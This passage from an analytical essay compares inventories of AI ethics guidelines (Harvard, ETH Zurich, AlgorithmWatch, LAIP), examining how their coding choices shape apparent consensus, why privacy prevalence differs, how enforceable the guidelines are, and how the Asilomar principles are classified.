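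There is therefore strong evidence that many issuers use the same few terms, although the reviews share too many documents to count as separate confirmations. The issuers have not agreed on what the terms require. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the principles of fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy have since entered legislation, but that the 84 documents never converged on how to put any principle into practice. It adds that the sources it cites on fairness still leave open which criterion to use for measuring it.

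## The Harvard report and the AlgorithmWatch inventory

Jessica Fjeld told the Berkman Klein Center that the Harvard project began with a clutter of open browser tabs and printouts. The documents shared some vocabulary, but Fjeld could not tell how similar they were and wanted "some kind of yardstick". The Harvard team therefore compared what the documents contain. AlgorithmWatch instead asked whether anyone could enforce the documents it collected.

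### Thirty-six documents and eight themes

Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) compared 36 prominent documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*. They chose the documents for variety and influence and did not try to build a complete collection. The documents were in five languages, including Chinese, which the ETH Zurich search did not cover.

The Harvard percentages apply only to these 36 documents and cannot be generalized to all AI principles, because the documents are not a random sample. Other issuers also copy influential documents, so a set of them probably looks more uniform than the whole field.

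The Harvard team read the documents by hand. After about twenty documents, most of them American or European, they settled on a list of 47 principles, which they used for the rest. They grouped the principles into eight themes. A document counts towards a theme if it contains at least one of the theme's principles.

| Theme | Documents (of 36) | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 36 | 100% |
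| Privacy | 35 | 97% |
| Accountability | 35 | 97% |
| Transparency and explainability | 34 | 94% |
| Safety and security | 29 | 81% |
| Professional responsibility | 28 | 78% |
| Human control of technology | 25 | 69% |
| Promotion of human values | 25 | 69% |

Fjeld and colleagues call the eight themes a "normative core" and see a growing consensus around them. They noticed that newer documents tended to cover all eight, which suggested that issuers were converging.

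By these figures, the average document covers 6.9 of the eight themes (86%), compared with 5.3 of eleven categories (48%) in the ETH Zurich review. Some of this difference comes from how the principles are grouped. A theme is at least as common as its most common principle, so grouping a rare principle with a common one hides how rare it is. For example, environmental responsibility falls under accountability, which appears in 97% of documents. The ETH Zurich review gave sustainability its own category, which appeared in 17%.

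The trend over time is better evidence of convergence, because the themes are the same for old and new documents. But some of the trend may reflect borrowing, since later issuers could read the earlier documents.

Fjeld and colleagues also hoped that their work would help to push a "fractured, global conversation" towards agreement. That aim is reasonable, but it makes their "normative core" partly a proposal for what the consensus should be.

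The Harvard report also found references to human rights, the subject of an earlier Berkman Klein Center project (2019), in 23 documents (64%). That count includes documents that only mention human rights in a preamble, which commits a company to little. It also includes documents that derive their principles from human rights law, which ties them to treaties that most states have ratified.

Fjeld and colleagues warn that covering more themes does not necessarily make a document better, because issuers write for different settings and audiences. A hospital, for example, may have good reason to leave some themes out of its guidelines.

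A more serious caveat is that the list of principles came mostly from American and European texts, so ideas from elsewhere had to fit existing headings, and some fit badly. The clearest case is the principle of fair competition in the Japanese government's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019), under which a country or company with a dominant share of AI resources must not use its position to collect data unfairly. This is a kind of fairness, but the Harvard report's fairness theme is mainly about discrimination against people, and none of the other seven themes is about market power.

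A coder can force a principle that fits none of the eight themes into the nearest one or leave it out. The consensus looks equally strong in both cases, because the table can show disagreement only over ideas that have their own theme. If the team had added a ninth theme for competition, the table would probably have shown eight widely shared concerns and one that few issuers mention.

### Why privacy reaches 97% at Harvard and 56% at Zurich

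Privacy appears in 35 of the 36 documents in the Harvard report but in only 47 of the 84 that Jobin and colleagues read. This gap of 41 percentage points is much too large to result from a few borderline passages.

Harvard's broader privacy category explains only about five points of the gap. Harvard's privacy theme includes several specific principles, such as consent and control over the use of one's data, while Jobin and colleagues counted only references to privacy and to personal or private information. But Harvard's general privacy principle already appears in 33 of the 36 documents, or 92%, so the specific principles add just two documents.

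Coding could explain more if the Zurich team had coded many mentions of privacy under other principles. They did treat violations of privacy as a harm under non-maleficence and put consent and control over personal data under freedom and autonomy. They cite 16 documents for these points, but they also cite 11 of those in their discussion of privacy.

Five do not. The team almost certainly counted one of them, the Norwegian data protection authority's report *Artificial intelligence and privacy*. The other four are from Accenture UK, a German ethics commission on automated driving, the AI Now Institute and IEEE. If the team missed all four, adding them would raise privacy to 51 of 84 documents, or 61%. The citations may be incomplete, so the true figure could be higher, but reaching 92% would take another 26 documents.

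The Harvard team selected prominent documents, whereas the Zurich team accepted almost any that took an ethical position on AI. The Zurich corpus includes a Finnish report on work, a paper on gender inclusion and a white paper on discrimination in machine learning. The Zurich team also coded only the relevant parts of many long texts, so a passage on privacy in a chapter they left out would not have counted.

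A hypothetical split shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 24 of the 84 documents resemble Harvard's and that 22 of those 24 (92%) mention privacy. Only 25 of the other 60 (42%) would then need to mention it to produce the Zurich total of 47. That share is low but possible for a mixture of specialised reports and short statements.

Some specialised documents raise the Zurich figure, though. At least six of the 84, including the Norwegian report and a white paper by Intel, are specifically about privacy or data protection. The choice of documents is still the most likely main cause of the gap, followed by differences in coding. Comparing how the two teams coded the documents they both read would settle this. If they agreed on those, the rest of the gap would have to come from the documents they did not share.

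### AlgorithmWatch's three classes

AlgorithmWatch recorded each document's issuer, country, year and type of organisation, but not which principles it contains, so readers cannot use the database to find out how common a principle such as privacy is. AlgorithmWatch classifies the documents mainly by whether the issuer has the means to enforce them, and says explicitly that this does not measure the quality of a document's ethics.

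The Canadian government has a document in each class. The last column counts the entries in the archived list.

| Class | Meaning | Canadian example | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement | The issuer has means or processes to sanction people who do not comply | *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* | 8 |
| Voluntary commitment | An organisation or person agrees to comply, but the text sets no consequences for failing to | *Responsible use of artificial intelligence* | 41 |
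| Recommendation | The issuer addresses others, or demands measures it cannot carry out itself | A white paper on responsible AI in government | 108 |

A company can meet the standard for a binding agreement by having an ethics board or ombudsperson whom people can contact about violations, even if that body can only question the company's decision. One of the eight entries is Google's external advisory council on AI, which Google dissolved in April 2019, about a week after announcing it.

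AlgorithmWatch left out adopted laws, reasoning that laws are binding by definition, so sorting them would be pointless. That makes sense for a database of guidelines, but it excludes rules once they become most enforceable. This partly explains why the inventory contains few binding agreements.

The distinction between recommendations and voluntary commitments can depend on who signs a text. AlgorithmWatch lists the OECD's principles as a recommendation, but lists the G20's principles, which came from the OECD's, as a voluntary commitment. The OECD calls its text a Recommendation, although the text also carries a political commitment.

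*In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020), AlgorithmWatch's report on its revised inventory, found that only ten of more than 160 documents had practical enforcement mechanisms. Companies relied heavily on voluntary commitments, while governments mostly made recommendations. The archived list shows the same pattern, with voluntary commitments making up 20 of its 38 private-sector entries and recommendations making up 34 of its 40 government entries. Companies can make promises about their own products, but many of the government texts are expert reports and strategies that advise others.

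AlgorithmWatch gives a total of 167 guidelines on the inventory's home page but 173 in its project description. The list itself has only 157 entries, and at least three documents appear in it twice, including the French government's AI strategy and an Internet Society policy paper.

AlgorithmWatch does not explain the discrepancies. The 173 may be a later count, or it may include duplicates that were since removed. The list contains eight binding agreements, while Haas and Gießler reported ten. It is also ten entries short of the 167 in its heading, and two of the missing entries may have been binding. Haas and Gießler may also have applied a slightly different test, or AlgorithmWatch may have reclassified two documents afterwards. The share of enforceable documents is 5% or 6% whichever count is right, so the discrepancy does not affect their main finding.

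### Are unenforceable guidelines worse than none?

Haas and Gießler argued that most of the guidelines they counted are too vague to apply and will probably fail to prevent damage. They asked whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce might do more harm than having none. As an example of ineffective guidelines, they cited IEEE's, which Facebook, Google and Twitter did not implement even though many of their engineers were IEEE members.

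An ineffective guideline is worse than none only if it displaces something better, most plausibly a law. This is the worry behind "ethics washing", and it is credible for companies that publish principles while lobbying against regulation. It is much less credible for trade unions or data protection authorities, whose recommendations often ask for regulation. AlgorithmWatch puts guidelines from all three kinds of organization in the same two classes of unenforceable documents.

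In an essay that accompanies the inventory, also by Haas and Gießler, AlgorithmWatch argues that guidelines shape research projects and expectations even without sanctions. Its evidence is that companies and institutions now discuss algorithmic bias almost by default when they introduce AI systems. This is suggestive at best, since research and scandals about biased systems could have had the same effect without any guidelines.

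The history of the EU's AI Act is firmer evidence. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published ethics guidelines in 2019, and AlgorithmWatch lists a draft of them as a recommendation. The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, refers to those guidelines in its preamble. The guidelines were unenforceable, but they helped to prepare a binding law. They may still have delayed it by a year or two, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them. However, they did not prevent it, contrary to the strongest version of the charge.

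The charge seems true of some issuers but not in general. Testing it properly would mean following the documents for several years and recording which ones companies applied, which legislators used and which served as an excuse for delay.

AlgorithmWatch could not do that because it had built the inventory from its own resources, without dedicated funding, and its attempts to crowdsource the work failed. The last update was in April 2020, and none of the listed documents has a later date. The inventory includes UNESCO's 2019 preliminary study of AI ethics, for instance, but not the Recommendation that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. AlgorithmWatch stopped accepting submissions in April 2024 and left the database online as an archive.

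### One document in four inventories

The Asilomar AI Principles, which are in all four inventories, end with five principles on longer-term issues. The first four are to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, to plan for advanced AI in proportion to how much it could change life on Earth, to work to mitigate catastrophic or existential risks, and to strictly control AI systems that improve or copy themselves. The fifth is that superintelligence should serve all humanity rather than one state or organisation.

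LAIP is the only inventory with a category for this subject, which it calls AGI/ASI. The result still depends on how much of the text the program searched. Zeng and colleagues usually took only the headings of principles, and the heading above the sentence on superintelligence is "Common Good", which is one of their keywords for Humanity. The principle counts towards Humanity but not AGI/ASI if the program searched only the heading, and towards both if it also searched the sentence. The other four principles contain none of the original AGI/ASI keywords, so the warning about existential risk does not count towards AGI/ASI, the topic it most obviously belongs to.

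Jobin and colleagues had no category for superintelligence, so they had to put ideas about it under more general headings. In their discussion of non-maleficence, they cite six documents that call for mitigating risks. These include the Asilomar principles, which are partly about the survival of humanity, and a statement by radiologists' societies on AI in medical imaging, which is about risks to patients. A reader who sees only that 60 of 84 documents mention non-maleficence cannot tell these concerns apart.

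None of Harvard's eight themes is about superintelligence either. The Asilomar principle on self-improving systems fits under safety and security or human control of technology, and the one on benefiting humanity fits under promotion of human values. A company that promises to test its chatbot before release is also marked as covering safety. The Harvard table would look much the same if the Asilomar conference had never discussed superintelligence, because the list's other principles on safety, human control and shared benefit would be marked under the same themes.

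AlgorithmWatch's database does not record the five principles. It lists the document as a voluntary commitment by an American civil society organisation, dated 2017. The label "voluntary commitment" suits the principles on how researchers should behave, since a researcher who signs can decide to cooperate on safety. It suits the principle on superintelligence less well, because most signatories will never be in a position to build such a system. For them, the principle works as a recommendation to the few companies that might.
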